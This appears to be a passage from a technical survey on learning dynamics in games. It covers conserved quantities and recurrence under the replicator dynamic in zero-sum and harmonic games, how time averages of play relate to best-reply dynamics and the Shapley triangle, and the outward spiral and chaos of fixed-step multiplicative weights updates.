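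The two rates cancel, so $x(1-x)\,y(1-y)$ stays constant. This product is 1/16 at the equilibrium and zero on the boundary. For any value in between, the points with that value form a closed loop around the equilibrium, and play goes round this loop forever.

Suppose player 1 starts with 90% heads and player 2 with 50%:

| Time | Player 1's probability of heads | Player 2's probability of heads |
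|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 50% |
| 2.0 | 50% | 10% |
| 4.0 | 10% | 50% |
| 6.0 | 50% | 90% |
| 8.0 | 90% | 50% |

Player 2 wants to mismatch, so they shift to tails. Player 1 follows, which makes heads attractive to player 2 again. Larger loops take longer because probabilities change slowly near 0 and 1. Tiny loops take about 6.3 units of time, and a loop in which the probabilities reach 99% takes 12.1.

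Player 1's expected payoff is $(2x-1)(2y-1)$. Player 1 loses about 0.51 in total over the first quarter of the cycle and wins it back over the second. The same happens in the other half, so neither player has a net gain over a full cycle.

### Total relative entropy

In matching pennies, the total relative entropy from the equilibrium is $-\tfrac12\log\big(16\,x(1-x)\,y(1-y)\big)$, so it stays constant too. The same is true in every two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium $(p, q)$. To see this, let $x$ and $y$ now be the players' whole mixed strategies and $u(x,y)$ player 1's expected payoff. As shown earlier, the relative entropy from $p$ to $x$ changes at a rate equal to the player's current payoff minus what $p$ would earn. For the two players this gives

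$$\frac{d}{dt}D(p\,\|\,x) = u(x,y)-u(p,y), \qquad \frac{d}{dt}D(q\,\|\,y) = u(x,q)-u(x,y).$$

The sum is $u(x,q)-u(p,y)$. Because the equilibrium is interior, all of player 1's actions earn the same against $q$, and all of player 2's earn the same against $p$. Both terms therefore equal the value of the game, so the sum is zero. In *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, Boone and Piliouras (2019) trace the first invariant of this kind to a 1984 paper by Ethan Akin and Viktor Losert.

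If the players learn at different rates, $D(p\,\|\,x)/\eta_1 + D(q\,\|\,y)/\eta_2$ stays constant instead. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, find a constant for every regulariser $h$ in the family discussed earlier, even if the two players use different ones. Each player with scores $s$ and equilibrium strategy $p$ contributes

$$\max_{x'}\Big\{\sum_a x'_a s_a - h(x')\Big\} - \sum_a p_a s_a.$$

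For entropy, this equals the relative entropy up to a constant. The result also holds for networks in which each player plays a zero-sum game with each neighbour, if the network has an interior equilibrium.

### Why play keeps returning

When two players have two actions each, there are only two free probabilities, so one constant is enough to keep play on a closed loop. With more actions, the constant only keeps play on a surface, and play doesn't have to repeat exactly. But it is Poincaré recurrent, which means that from almost every starting point, it returns arbitrarily close to that point infinitely often. Piliouras and Jeff Shamma proved this for the replicator dynamic in 2014, and Mertikopoulos and colleagues extended it to other regularisers.

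The proof uses the differences between a player's scores as coordinates, since the flow preserves volume in them. It also needs these differences to stay bounded, which follows from the constant. If the total relative entropy is $C$, then no term in it can be too large, and Boone and Piliouras derive the bound

$$x_a \;\ge\; \exp\!\Big(-\frac{C+H(p)}{p_a}\Big),$$

where $H(p)$ is the Shannon entropy of $p$. For the matching pennies cycle above, $C$ is about 0.51 and the bound is 0.09, close to the true minimum of 0.1.

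The last step is Poincaré's recurrence theorem, proved in 1890. Take a small region $U$ of starting points, and let $W$ be the set of points in $U$ from which play is not in $U$ at any of the times 1, 2, 3 and so on. The flow carries $W$ to a set of the same volume at each of these times, and no two of these sets overlap. For example, if the sets at times 3 and 5 shared a point, running time backwards by 3 units would give a point of $W$ that play had reached from $W$ in 2 units, which contradicts the definition of $W$. Infinitely many non-overlapping sets of equal volume fit in a bounded region only if that volume is zero, so $W$ has volume zero. Almost every path that starts in $U$ therefore returns to it, and the same argument applies after each return.

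A single population needs a separate proof. It behaves like two players who start from the same strategy, but such starting points have zero volume among all pairs of strategies, so a result about almost every pair doesn't cover them. A single population also doesn't preserve volume in every game. If $A_{ab}$ is the payoff of $a$ against $b$, Boone and Piliouras show that the divergence is

$$\sum_a x_a A_{aa} - \sum_{a,b} x_a x_b A_{ab}.$$

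In a zero-sum game, every action earns zero against itself and the average payoff is zero, so both terms vanish. Recurrence then follows as before if there is an interior equilibrium. With three actions, Boone and Piliouras prove that every interior path is a closed loop or a rest point. *Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the dynamic of a single population in such games as a system of coupled oscillators. This form also covers populations with a continuous range of traits.

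### Games without an interior equilibrium

Some zero-sum games have actions that no equilibrium uses. Any average of equilibria is also an equilibrium, so there is an equilibrium $(p,q)$ that includes every action used in any of them. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that it can be chosen so that every other action earns strictly less than its player's equilibrium payoff. As long as either player uses any of these other actions, $u(x,q)-u(p,y)$ is negative and the total relative entropy falls. It can't fall below zero, so these actions die out.

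*A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games* (Engel and Piliouras, 2023) gives an example in which player 1 of matching pennies has a third action that always loses 2. If player 1 chooses it with probability $x_3$, the total relative entropy falls at the rate $2x_3$. The total starts at $\log(3/2)$, or about 0.41, if both players initially give their actions equal probability. It can't fall below zero, so the integral of $x_3$ over all time is at most about 0.2.

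Once the actions that no equilibrium uses have nearly disappeared, play evolves almost as it would in the smaller game without them. If the only equilibrium is pure, play converges to it. Otherwise, play usually keeps cycling.

Boone and Piliouras add a fourth action, fork, to rock–paper–scissors in a single population. Fork loses 10 to each of the others. If all four start at 25%, fork dies out and the others converge to one third each. But if the population starts with 18.75% rock, 31.25% paper, 25% scissors and 25% fork, it approaches a cycle. The other three each get the same bonus from playing against fork, so the bonus cancels in their payoff differences. Their relative shares therefore follow the ordinary rock–paper–scissors cycle, with the speed multiplied by one minus fork's share. On the limiting cycle, each share swings between about 24% and 43%.

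### Averages still approach equilibrium

Let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be the players' average strategies up to time $T$, and $\bar u$ player 1's average payoff. Payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy, so if player 1 had always played action $a$, the average payoff would have been $u(a,\bar y)$. With $n$ and $m$ actions and even starts, the regret bounds are

$$\max_a u(a,\bar y) - \bar u \;\le\; \frac{\log n}{T}, \qquad \bar u - \min_b u(\bar x,b) \;\le\; \frac{\log m}{T}.$$

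Adding them eliminates $\bar u$:

$$\max_a u(a,\bar y) - \min_b u(\bar x,b) \;\le\; \frac{\log n+\log m}{T}.$$

If the players used $\bar x$ and $\bar y$, player 1 could gain at most $\max_a u(a,\bar y)-u(\bar x,\bar y)$ by deviating, and player 2 could gain at most $u(\bar x,\bar y)-\min_b u(\bar x,b)$. These gains add up to the left side of the inequality, so the average strategies approach the set of equilibria. The two regret bounds also show that player 1's average payoff is at most $(\log n)/T$ below the value of the game and at most $(\log m)/T$ above it.

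For matching pennies at $T = 100$, the bound on the joint gain is $2(\log 2)/100$, or about 0.014. An even start is the equilibrium of this game, so the actual gain is zero. For other starts, the initial probabilities replace $1/n$ and $1/m$ in the bound, which is about 0.030 at $T = 100$ for the cycle that starts at 90% and 50%. After 12 full cycles, at $T = 95.8$, the averages are exactly 1/2 and neither player could gain anything. Half a cycle later, player 2's average is slightly below 1/2, and player 1 could gain 0.022 by always choosing tails.

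How useful this is depends on the application. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues point out that one can average the strategies after a simulation, but a real population may be far from the average at any given time.

Skoulakis, Fiez and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared*, extend both recurrence and the convergence of averages to games whose payoffs change in response to play. In one example, the strategies of a generalised rock–paper–scissors game receive bonuses $\mu w_a$ from an environment, and a strategy's bonus shrinks when the strategy is common:

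$$\dot w_a = w_a\Big(\sum_b w_b x_b - x_a\Big).$$

This is the replicator equation for a second player who loses 1 whenever its action matches the population's. We can therefore treat the changing game as a fixed game with an extra player. If $p$ is the even mix, $D(p\,\|\,x)+\mu D(p\,\|\,w)$ stays constant.

### Chaos and noise

Recurrent play can be hard to predict. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (*Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, 2002) simulate rock–paper–scissors between two replicator players, where a tie pays $\varepsilon$ to player 1 and $-\varepsilon$ to player 2. The game is still zero-sum, and the even mix is still its only equilibrium.

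They measure chaos by the largest Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which two nearby paths separate. Both players start with 50% rock. Player 2 splits the rest evenly, while player 1 starts with only a little paper:

| Player 1's initial share of paper | $\varepsilon = 0$ | $\varepsilon = 0.25$ | $\varepsilon = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001 | 0.049 | 0.062 |
| 2% | 0.001 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
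| 3% | 0.000 | 0.017 | 0.028 |
| 4% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.012 |
| 5% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

When ties are worth nothing, the Lyapunov exponents are zero up to numerical error and the motion is regular. When $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and play starts with 1% paper, a small difference between two starting points doubles about every 14 units of time. Regular and chaotic paths lie close together, so it is hard to predict which kind a given start will produce. Two players with three actions each have four free probabilities, the smallest number that allows this type of chaos in continuous time.

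The regret bound holds even when play is chaotic, so long-run average payoffs still equal the value of the game. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (2025) contrasts this with its own model, in which learners with fixed step sizes earn less than they would at equilibrium. But payoffs fluctuate along a chaotic path, and Sato and colleagues note that a risk-averse player would prefer the equilibrium.

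Sato and colleagues also argue that regular cycles are implausible for intelligent players, because anyone who noticed the pattern could exploit it. But the regret bound limits the total profit from exploiting a replicator player, so the average profit over time goes to zero.

The conserved quantity disappears if the payoffs or the learning rule change slightly. If the two players' payoffs for a tie don't sum to zero, such as −0.1 and 0.05, play in the simulations moves out to the boundary and spends longer and longer near each pure strategy. *Coupled Replicator Equations* reports that play can show limit cycles and chaos if players discount old payoffs.

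Engel and Piliouras add random shocks to the replicator equation. The shocks don't favour any direction, but they raise relative entropy on average because it is a convex function of the strategies. In a zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, nothing offsets this increase. In the long run, the players spend almost all their time close to pure strategies, however weak the noise is. In matching pennies, the players keep returning to all four combinations of heads and tails.

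### Harmonic games

Harmonic games have a different kind of conflict from zero-sum games. At every combination of pure actions, the payoff changes from all possible deviations by single players add up to zero:

$$\sum_i\sum_b \big(u_i(b;\,a_{-i}) - u_i(a)\big) = 0 \quad\text{for every } a.$$

Here $a$ lists everyone's actions, and $u_i(b;\,a_{-i})$ is player $i$'s payoff from switching to $b$ while the others keep theirs. Matching pennies is harmonic. If both players choose heads, player 1 would lose 2 by switching and player 2 would gain 2, so the changes cancel. The same is true of the other three combinations.

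Adding up the replicator equations for the logarithms of all probabilities gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\sum_i\sum_b \log x_{i,b} = \sum_i\sum_b \big(v_{i,b}-\bar v_i\big).$$

The right side is the harmonic sum averaged over the actions that players might draw. A game is therefore harmonic exactly when the product of all players' action probabilities stays constant. In matching pennies, this product is $x(1-x)\,y(1-y)$.

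The product is largest when everyone mixes evenly, so play that starts at the even mix stays there. The even mix is therefore an equilibrium of every harmonic game. The zero-sum version of the A/B game has recurrent play but isn't harmonic, because its only equilibrium is at $(1/3,\,1/3)$. Some harmonic games aren't zero-sum and can't be made zero-sum by changing the payoffs in ways that preserve every player's gains from deviating.

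*A geometric decomposition of finite games* proves that play is recurrent in every harmonic game, with any number of players. The product of the probabilities stays constant, and no probability exceeds 1, so each probability is at least as large as the product. The differences between scores therefore stay bounded, and Poincaré's theorem applies as before.

The paper also proves that the replicator dynamic preserves volume in the Shahshahani metric exactly when the game is harmonic. It describes as surprising the fact that this property implies a conserved quantity. The implication holds because, for a small region, Shahshahani volume equals volume in score differences multiplied by the square root of the product of all probabilities. The dynamic preserves volume in score differences in every game, so it preserves Shahshahani volume only if that product stays constant.

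### Splitting a game into two parts

Ozan Candogan and colleagues proved that every finite game is the sum of a potential game and a harmonic game. The split is unique up to payoff changes that don't affect anyone's gains from deviating.

In the zero-sum version of the A/B game, the harmonic part is matching pennies with payoffs of ±0.75. The potential part gives player 1 a bonus of 0.5 for choosing A and player 2 a bonus of 0.5 for choosing B. On its own, the potential part would lead player 1 to A and player 2 to B, but in the combined game it only moves the centre of the cycle from $(1/2,\,1/2)$ to $(1/3,\,1/3)$.

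A different potential part can end the cycling. Take matching pennies and add $c$ times a coordination game in which both players earn 1 if they match and −1 if they don't. The equations become

$$\dot x = (1+c)\,x(1-x)(4y-2), \qquad \dot y = -(1-c)\,y(1-y)(4x-2).$$

For $c$ between 0 and 1, these are the equations of matching pennies between players with learning rates $1+c$ and $1-c$, so play still follows closed loops. At $c = 1$, player 2 is indifferent and stops moving. For $c > 1$, both players want to match, and from almost every starting point they converge to matching pure actions.

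## How do time averages of play relate to best-reply dynamics?

In any two-player game, a replicator player's current strategy is nearly a best reply to the opponent's average past play, so time averages of replicator play behave in the long run like those of players who always choose best replies. In a zero-sum game, for example, replicator play can circle forever while its time average approaches equilibrium.

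### Fictitious play and the best-reply dynamic

George Brown introduced fictitious play in 1951 as a way to solve games. In each round, every player assumes that the opponent will choose actions with the same frequencies as in the past, and plays a best reply to those frequencies. In the A/B game, A is the better action against an opponent who chooses A more than a third of the time. A player whose opponent has chosen A in 4 of 10 rounds therefore plays A.

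In continuous time, let $\bar x$ be a player's average strategy so far and $b$ a best reply to the opponent's average strategy. Fictitious play is then

$$\frac{d\bar x}{dt} = \frac{1}{t}\,(b-\bar x).$$

The factor $1/t$ appears because new play changes the average less as the history gets longer. If we measure time by $\tau = \log t$ instead, the factor disappears, and writing $x$ for the moving strategy gives the best-reply dynamic:

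$$\frac{dx}{d\tau} = b - x.$$

Itzhak Gilboa and Akihiko Matsui introduced this equation in 1991 as a model of a population. In each short interval, a small fraction of individuals switch to a best reply to the current population. As long as the best reply stays the same, the population moves towards it in a straight line. If several strategies tie as best replies, $b$ can be any mixture of them, so more than one path can leave the same point. Unlike the replicator dynamic, this dynamic can introduce strategies that nobody is using.

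### The time-average theorem

The theorem of Hofbauer and colleagues starts from the softmax formula. Suppose that a replicator player begins with an even mix, and let $V_a(t)$ be the cumulative payoff of action $a$. Then $x_a(t)$ is proportional to

$$e^{V_a(t)} = \exp\!\Big(\frac{V_a(t)/t}{1/t}\Big).$$

The player therefore applies a softmax to the average payoffs $V_a(t)/t$, with a temperature of $1/t$. The temperature is the inverse of a learning rate, so as the temperature falls, the choice becomes more sensitive to payoff differences. If one action's average payoff is 0.1 below another's, the odds of playing it rather than the better action are about 1 to 2.7 at $t = 10$ and about 1 to 22,000 at $t = 100$.

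The softmax maximises expected payoff plus $1/t$ times the entropy, and the entropy is at most $\log n$ for $n$ actions. The player's strategy therefore earns, against the average payoffs, at most $(\log n)/t$ less than a best reply. A non-uniform initial strategy adds $(\log x_a(0))/t$ to the average payoff of each action $a$, and this term also goes to zero as $t$ grows.

In a two-player game, payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy. An action's average payoff over time therefore equals its payoff against the opponent's average strategy. The same is true in a single population whose members meet in random pairs. So $x(t)$ is nearly a best reply to average play, and the average itself satisfies

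$$\frac{d\bar x}{d\tau} = x - \bar x.$$

This is the best-reply dynamic with an error that vanishes over time.

The current strategy doesn't have to become pure. In matching pennies, the time averages approach the equilibrium so quickly that the score differences stay bounded. Every strategy is a best reply to the equilibrium, so the players can keep cycling.

Mertikopoulos and Sandholm extend the theorem to the other regularisers discussed earlier, including non-steep ones. Sorin also allows the learning rate to change over time, as long as the rate multiplied by $t$ goes to infinity.

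### Where the averages can end up

If the time averages of play converge in a two-player game and every action starts with positive probability, the limit is a Nash equilibrium. To see why, suppose some action earns less than another against the limit. Its score then falls behind at a steady rate, so its current probability goes to zero, and so does its average probability. The limit therefore includes only best replies. In particular, the average over one lap of a periodic interior path is an interior equilibrium.

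Even when the averages don't converge, they have a limit set, which consists of the states they keep coming back to. Hofbauer and colleagues prove that this limit set lies in the global attractor of the best-reply dynamic, the set of all states on paths that extend forever into both the past and the future. In zero-sum games, the global attractor is the set of Nash equilibria, which gives another proof that the averages converge to this set.

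The limit set must also be internally chain transitive. As with shrinking steps, this means we can get from any of its points to any other, without leaving the set, by following the dynamic and making arbitrarily small jumps. The stretches between jumps can be as long as we like. A rest point and a closed loop both have this property. A path from one rest point to another doesn't, unless there is also a way back.

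The single-population A/B game shows how much this second condition can add. The best-reply dynamic can stay at the interior equilibrium, where A's share is 1/3, for any length of time and then leave in either direction. The global attractor therefore contains every share from 0 to 1 and excludes nothing. But a population that has left 1/3 can't return, even if small jumps are allowed. The only internally chain transitive sets are the three equilibria, so the averages must converge to one of them.

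### Rock–paper–scissors and the Shapley triangle

Consider rock–paper–scissors in a single population, where a win earns $a$, a loss costs $b$ and a tie earns nothing. Let $g(x)$ be the highest payoff that any strategy earns against the population $x$. Under the best-reply dynamic, the population moves towards the strategy with this payoff. Since that strategy earns zero against itself,

$$\frac{dg}{d\tau} = -g.$$

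The three strategies' payoffs always add up to $a-b$, so their maximum $g$ is at least $(a-b)/3$. It equals this value only at the even mix.

If $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, $g$ can't fall below 1/3. A population that plays only rock starts at $g = 2$, because paper would earn 2. It reaches the even mix at $\tau = \log 6$, or about 1.79, after changing direction infinitely many times. The even mix is the global attractor, so time averages of replicator play converge to it. As shown earlier, replicator play itself also converges in this case.

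If $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, the even mix has $g = -1/3$. From any other state, $g$ approaches zero without reaching $-1/3$. The states where $g = 0$ form a triangle around the even mix, with these shares of rock, paper and scissors at its corners:

$$\tfrac17(4,\,1,\,2), \qquad \tfrac17(2,\,4,\,1), \qquad \tfrac17(1,\,2,\,4).$$

This is the Shapley triangle, named after Lloyd Shapley, who showed in 1964 that fictitious play can cycle forever. The best-reply dynamic goes round it endlessly, taking $\log 2$ units of $\tau$ for each side, so ordinary time $t$ doubles on each side.

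The global attractor is now the triangle together with its interior. Between the even mix and the triangle, $g$ always rises towards zero, and small jumps can't undo this, so the only internally chain transitive sets are the even mix and the triangle's boundary. The theorem therefore proves that averages of replicator play approach one of these two sets. Hofbauer and colleagues note that determining which one requires a more direct argument.

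*Time Averages for Heteroclinic Attractors* (Gaunersdorfer, 1991) gives an example using rock-paper-scissors. Every interior path approaches the boundary unless it starts at the even mix. Nearly everyone plays rock for a while, then paper, then scissors, and the cycle repeats. If the population stays near rock for a time $T$, the share of scissors shrinks to about $e^{-bT}$. Once paper takes over, scissors grows at rate $a$, so it takes a time of about $bT/a$ to become common again. Each stay is therefore about $b/a$ times as long as the one before, while the switches between them take a bounded time.

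The following table shows how the averages change when $b/a = 2$. It ignores the switches and assumes stays of exactly 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, beginning with rock.

| Time | Stay just ended | Average rock | Average paper | Average scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Scissors | 0.143 | 0.286 | 0.571 |
| 15 | Rock | 0.600 | 0.133 | 0.267 |
| 31 | Paper | 0.290 | 0.581 | 0.129 |
| 63 | Scissors | 0.143 | 0.286 | 0.571 |
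| 127 | Rock | 0.575 | 0.142 | 0.283 |
| 255 | Paper | 0.286 | 0.573 | 0.141 |

At the end of each stay, the time averages are close to a corner of the Shapley triangle. They never converge, because the latest stay always makes up about half of the history.

The regret formula also shows that the time averages do not approach the even mix. The average payoff of the best fixed strategy is $g(\bar x)$, and it differs from the population's own average payoff by at most a constant divided by $t$. The population's payoff is close to zero when almost everyone plays the same strategy, which happens for a growing fraction of the time. Its average payoff therefore goes to zero, which is more than the $-1/3$ it would earn at equilibrium. So $g(\bar x)$ also goes to zero, whereas it would approach $-1/3$ if the averages approached the even mix.

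Viossat (2012), in *Game dynamics and Nash equilibria*, uses the Shapley triangle to build games in which equilibrium is an even worse guide to play. One game has six strategies in two groups of three. Each group is a rock–paper–scissors game with wins of 1 and losses of more than 1. The only Nash equilibrium mixes the first group's three strategies equally. But as the best-reply dynamic cycles within that group, it approaches a corner of the group's Shapley triangle where a strategy from the second group earns more. The population then switches to the second group and cycles there forever. From almost every starting point, all the strategies in the equilibrium die out. Viossat proves the same result for the replicator dynamic in a game with seven strategies.

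### Three or more players

With three players, payoffs depend on products of the opponents' probabilities, and the average of a product generally isn't the product of the averages. Suppose an action earns 1 if both opponents choose heads and 0 otherwise. If the opponents both choose heads half the time and both choose tails the other half, the action earns 1/2 on average. It would earn only 1/4 against their average strategies. A replicator player responds to the average payoff of 1/2, which reflects the correlation in the opponents' play.

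The theorem therefore fails for general games with three or more players. Hofbauer and colleagues cite a three-player counterexample by Plank, in which the time average of a periodic path isn't a Nash equilibrium. The theorem still holds for games with linear incentives, where each opponent contributes separately to the difference between a player's payoffs from two actions.

One such game is James Jordan's three-player matching pennies, where player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to differ from player 1. Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer's *Fictitious play, Shapley polygons, and the replicator equation* (1995) had already shown that time averages of replicator paths approach the same polygon as best-reply paths in this game, as well as in rock–paper–scissors and Shapley's original example.

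In *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) connect the two dynamics for any number of players, but their result concerns current play instead of averages. They call a repeating sequence of pure profiles stable if play from an open set of starting scores follows it forever and approaches the same long-run pattern. They prove that a sequence is stable under the replicator dynamic exactly when it is stable for players who always choose the highest-scoring action. The two rules agree more closely as score differences grow, because the softmax then puts almost all the probability on the leading action.

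This makes stability easier to test. When players always choose the leading action, their scores move in straight lines between switches, so one lap of the sequence multiplies the list of scores by a fixed matrix. In a stable sequence, this matrix has a single largest eigenvalue, greater than 1, which is the factor by which each lap lengthens. Scores along the corresponding eigenvector must also produce the sequence. The four-step cycle in matching pennies fails the test because its laps don't lengthen, and different starting points lead to different loops.

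### Keeping the temperature fixed

In smooth fictitious play, players apply a softmax with a fixed temperature $\lambda$ to average payoffs. With $\lambda = 0.1$, an action whose average payoff is 0.1 below another's is 0.37 times as likely to be played, however long the history. If play converges, it converges to a quantal response equilibrium for that temperature, which is usually not a Nash equilibrium.

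Fixing the temperature also weakens the regret guarantee. The player's learning rate on cumulative payoffs is $1/(\lambda t)$, so the bound on average regret stays at $\lambda\log n$ instead of shrinking over time as it does for a replicator player. Exact fictitious play, which has a temperature of zero, has no such guarantee against arbitrary opponents.

A high enough temperature can stabilise the even mix in rock–paper–scissors with $a = 1$ and $b = 2$. Near the even mix, deviations in the averages grow at a rate of

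$$\frac{1}{6\lambda} - 1$$

per unit of $\tau$. They die out if $\lambda$ is above 1/6 and grow if it is below. The replicator player's temperature drops below 1/6 at $t = 6$ and continues to fall.

Below the threshold, the averages cycle more and more slowly, as they do under the replicator dynamic. *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins, 2009) shows that if players give recent rounds more weight, their beliefs instead cycle at a roughly constant speed, so the long-run average of play can converge. As the temperature and the rate of forgetting go to zero, this average approaches the time average of the best-reply dynamic over one lap of the Shapley triangle.

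In the symmetric game, that average is the even mix, so someone who looked only at average play could mistake the cycle for equilibrium. Benaïm and colleagues suggest that this explains laboratory markets in which average prices matched a mixed equilibrium even though prices kept cycling. They also give an example where the two predictions are easy to tell apart, a rock–paper–scissors game with a fourth strategy that players use 85% of the time in the only Nash equilibrium and never use in the cycle.

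## What does the discrete update do that the continuous dynamic does not?

With a fixed step size, the multiplicative weights update moves away from the interior equilibrium of a zero-sum game, whereas the replicator dynamic circles it forever. In congestion games where the replicator dynamic always converges, the update can cycle or behave chaotically if the steps are large. Both effects come from terms of order $\eta^2$, which disappear in the continuous limit.

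### The outward spiral in zero-sum games

Let $p$ be a player's equilibrium strategy and $\bar v$ the player's current average payoff. One round of the update changes the relative entropy by

$$D(p\,\|\,x(t+1)) - D(p\,\|\,x(t)) = \eta\Big(\bar v - \sum_a p_a v_a\Big) + \log\sum_a x_a e^{\eta(v_a-\bar v)}.$$

The first term is $\eta$ times the rate of change under the replicator dynamic. In a zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, the two players' first terms sum to zero. The last term is zero if all the player's actions earn the same payoff and positive otherwise. For small steps it is about $\eta^2\sigma^2/2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of payoffs across actions. The total relative entropy therefore rises in every round by about $\eta^2/2$ times the sum of the two players' variances.

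In matching pennies, suppose player 1 chooses heads with probability 0.6, player 2 chooses heads with probability 0.5, and $\eta = 0.1$. Player 1 is indifferent, so player 1's probabilities don't change. Player 2 earns −0.2 from heads and 0.2 from tails, so player 2's probability of heads falls to 0.49. The total relative entropy from the equilibrium rises from 0.0204 to 0.0206. With $\sigma^2 = 0.04$ for player 2, the formula gives the same increase, $0.005\times 0.04 = 0.0002$.

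Close to this equilibrium, each round moves the pair of log-odds at right angles to its current position. By Pythagoras, the distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$ per round. With $\eta = 0.1$, one lap takes 63 rounds and ends 37% further out. Reducing $\eta$ to $0.01$ slows the growth to 3% per lap but does not stop it.

Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that play moves away from interior equilibria in this way. Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, independently proves the same for networks of zero-sum games, where players may have different step sizes. Unless play starts at an equilibrium, it approaches the boundary, meaning that for any $\delta > 0$, there is a time after which some action always has a probability below $\delta$. If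 the total relative entropy stayed bounded, play would remain in a region where the payoff variances have a positive minimum. The total would then rise by at least a fixed amount per round, contradicting the bound. Poincaré recurrence therefore fails for every fixed step size, however small.

Different actions have tiny probabilities at different times. Cheung shows that if a two-player zero-sum game has a unique, interior equilibrium, then for small enough steps at least two probabilities each fall below any given positive level infinitely often and rise above some fixed level infinitely often. Relative entropy describes this motion poorly because it is infinite everywhere on the boundary. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) uses volumes instead, and shows that in almost all zero-sum games play can get close to a combination of pure actions, even if the only equilibrium is fully mixed.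 The theorem doesn't cover ordinary rock–paper–scissors.

### Why the averages can still be close to equilibrium

The term that drives the spiral also appeared in the regret bound. Divided by $\eta$, it is what a player loses by holding the strategy fixed during a round. The strategies can therefore spiral outwards while regret stays low, as long as these losses are small on average. In matching pennies, the general bound on the players' combined average regret approaches $\eta$ over time. With $\eta = 0.1$, it guarantees that the average strategies end up close enough to equilibrium that the players' possible gains from deviating add up to at most about 0.1.

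The averages are probably much closer than that. Player 1's log-odds $z_1$ of heads change by $\eta(4y-2)$ per round, where $y$ is player 2's probability of heads. Adding up $T$ rounds gives

$$\text{average of } y - \tfrac12 = \frac{z_1(T)-z_1(0)}{4\eta T}.$$

The average converges to 1/2 if the log-odds grow more slowly than $T$. Far from the equilibrium, payoff variances are substantial only while a player is switching between heads and tails, and the time between switches grows as the spiral widens. A rough calculation for small steps suggests that the log-odds grow like $\eta\sqrt{8T}$, so the error in the average is at most about $0.7/\sqrt T$.

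Bailey and Piliouras prove a related result for gradient descent, which uses a squared penalty instead of entropy, in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019). In zero-sum games with two actions per player, average regret vanishes even with a fixed step size, although play diverges from the equilibrium. They expect this to extend to other regularisers and larger games.

### Small differences between starting points

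The replicator dynamic preserves volume in score differences, but the discrete update doesn't. In matching pennies, one round multiplies the area of a small region of log-odds by

$$1 + 16\eta^2\,x(1-x)\,y(1-y).$$

At the equilibrium with $\eta = 0.1$, this factor is 1.01, so the area doubles in about 70 rounds. A region can't keep growing in area while all its points stay close together, so some nearby starting points must separate.

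Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, use this argument to prove that the update is Lyapunov chaotic in zero-sum games. A tiny difference in scores doubles in at most order $1/\eta^2$ rounds. The result also covers many other regularisers, networks of players, and step sizes that differ or shrink slowly. Cheung and Piliouras compare this behaviour to two political parties whose positions are moderate on average but swing between extremes.

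This kind of chaos concerns scores, and near the boundary a large difference in scores may correspond to a tiny difference in probabilities. Even a regular outward spiral pulls nearby points apart, so the doubling doesn't by itself imply erratic motion.

### Overshooting in a congestion game

Falniowski and Mertikopoulos study a game in which members of one population meet in random pairs and do better if they choose different actions. If both choose the same action, they earn 0. Otherwise the A-player and the B-player each earn a positive amount, which may differ. Scale these two gains to sum to 1, and let $p$ be the gain of the A-player. If the share of A is $x$, then A earns $p - x$ more than B, and the replicator dynamic is

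$$\dot x = x(1-x)(p-x).$$

The population converges to $p$ from every interior starting point. Under the multiplicative weights update, the log-odds of A rise by $\eta(p-x)$ in each round. A small deviation from $p$ is therefore multiplied by

$$1-\eta\,p(1-p).$$

When $\eta$ is above $1/(p(1-p))$, the population overshoots the equilibrium in each round. The overshoots shrink as long as $\eta$ is below $2/(p(1-p))$, and Falniowski and Mertikopoulos prove that the population converges from every interior start up to and including this threshold. Above it, the equilibrium repels nearby play. For $p = 0.45$ the threshold is about 8.08. (A figure caption in the preprint gives 22/9, which is an arithmetic slip.)

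The next table shows the share of A for $p = 0.45$ and $\eta = 12$, starting from 30%. Imitation is the rule in which agents copy peers with higher payoffs. It is an Euler step on the shares.

| Round | Exponential weights | Imitation | Linear weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.722 | 0.678 | 0.407 |
| 2 | 0.091 | 0.081 | 0.439 |
| 3 | 0.881 | 0.409 | 0.447 |
| 4 | 0.040 | 0.527 | 0.449 |
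| 5 | 0.851 | 0.296 | 0.450 |

Exponential weights settle into a cycle between about 86% and 4%. Linear weights converge for any step size. The average payoff in this game is $x(1-x)$, and dividing by $1+\eta x(1-x)$ shortens the step so that the population moves a fraction

$$\frac{\eta x(1-x)}{1+\eta x(1-x)}$$

of the way to $p$. This fraction is always below 1, so the population never overshoots. An extremely large step would take it almost exactly to the equilibrium in one round.

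Imitation has the same stability threshold as exponential weights, but its step size also has an upper limit, above which shares could leave the range from 0 to 1. If $p$ is below 1/3 or above 2/3, this limit is lower than the threshold, so every permitted step size leads to convergence. If $p$ is between about 0.444 and 0.556, imitation becomes chaotic for step sizes close to the limit.

### Li–Yorke chaos

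A rule is chaotic in the sense of Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke if it has an uncountable set of starting points such that the trajectories from any two of them come arbitrarily close together infinitely often but also move apart again infinitely often. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos show that the exponential weights rule is chaotic in this sense for all sufficiently large step sizes unless $p = 1/2$.

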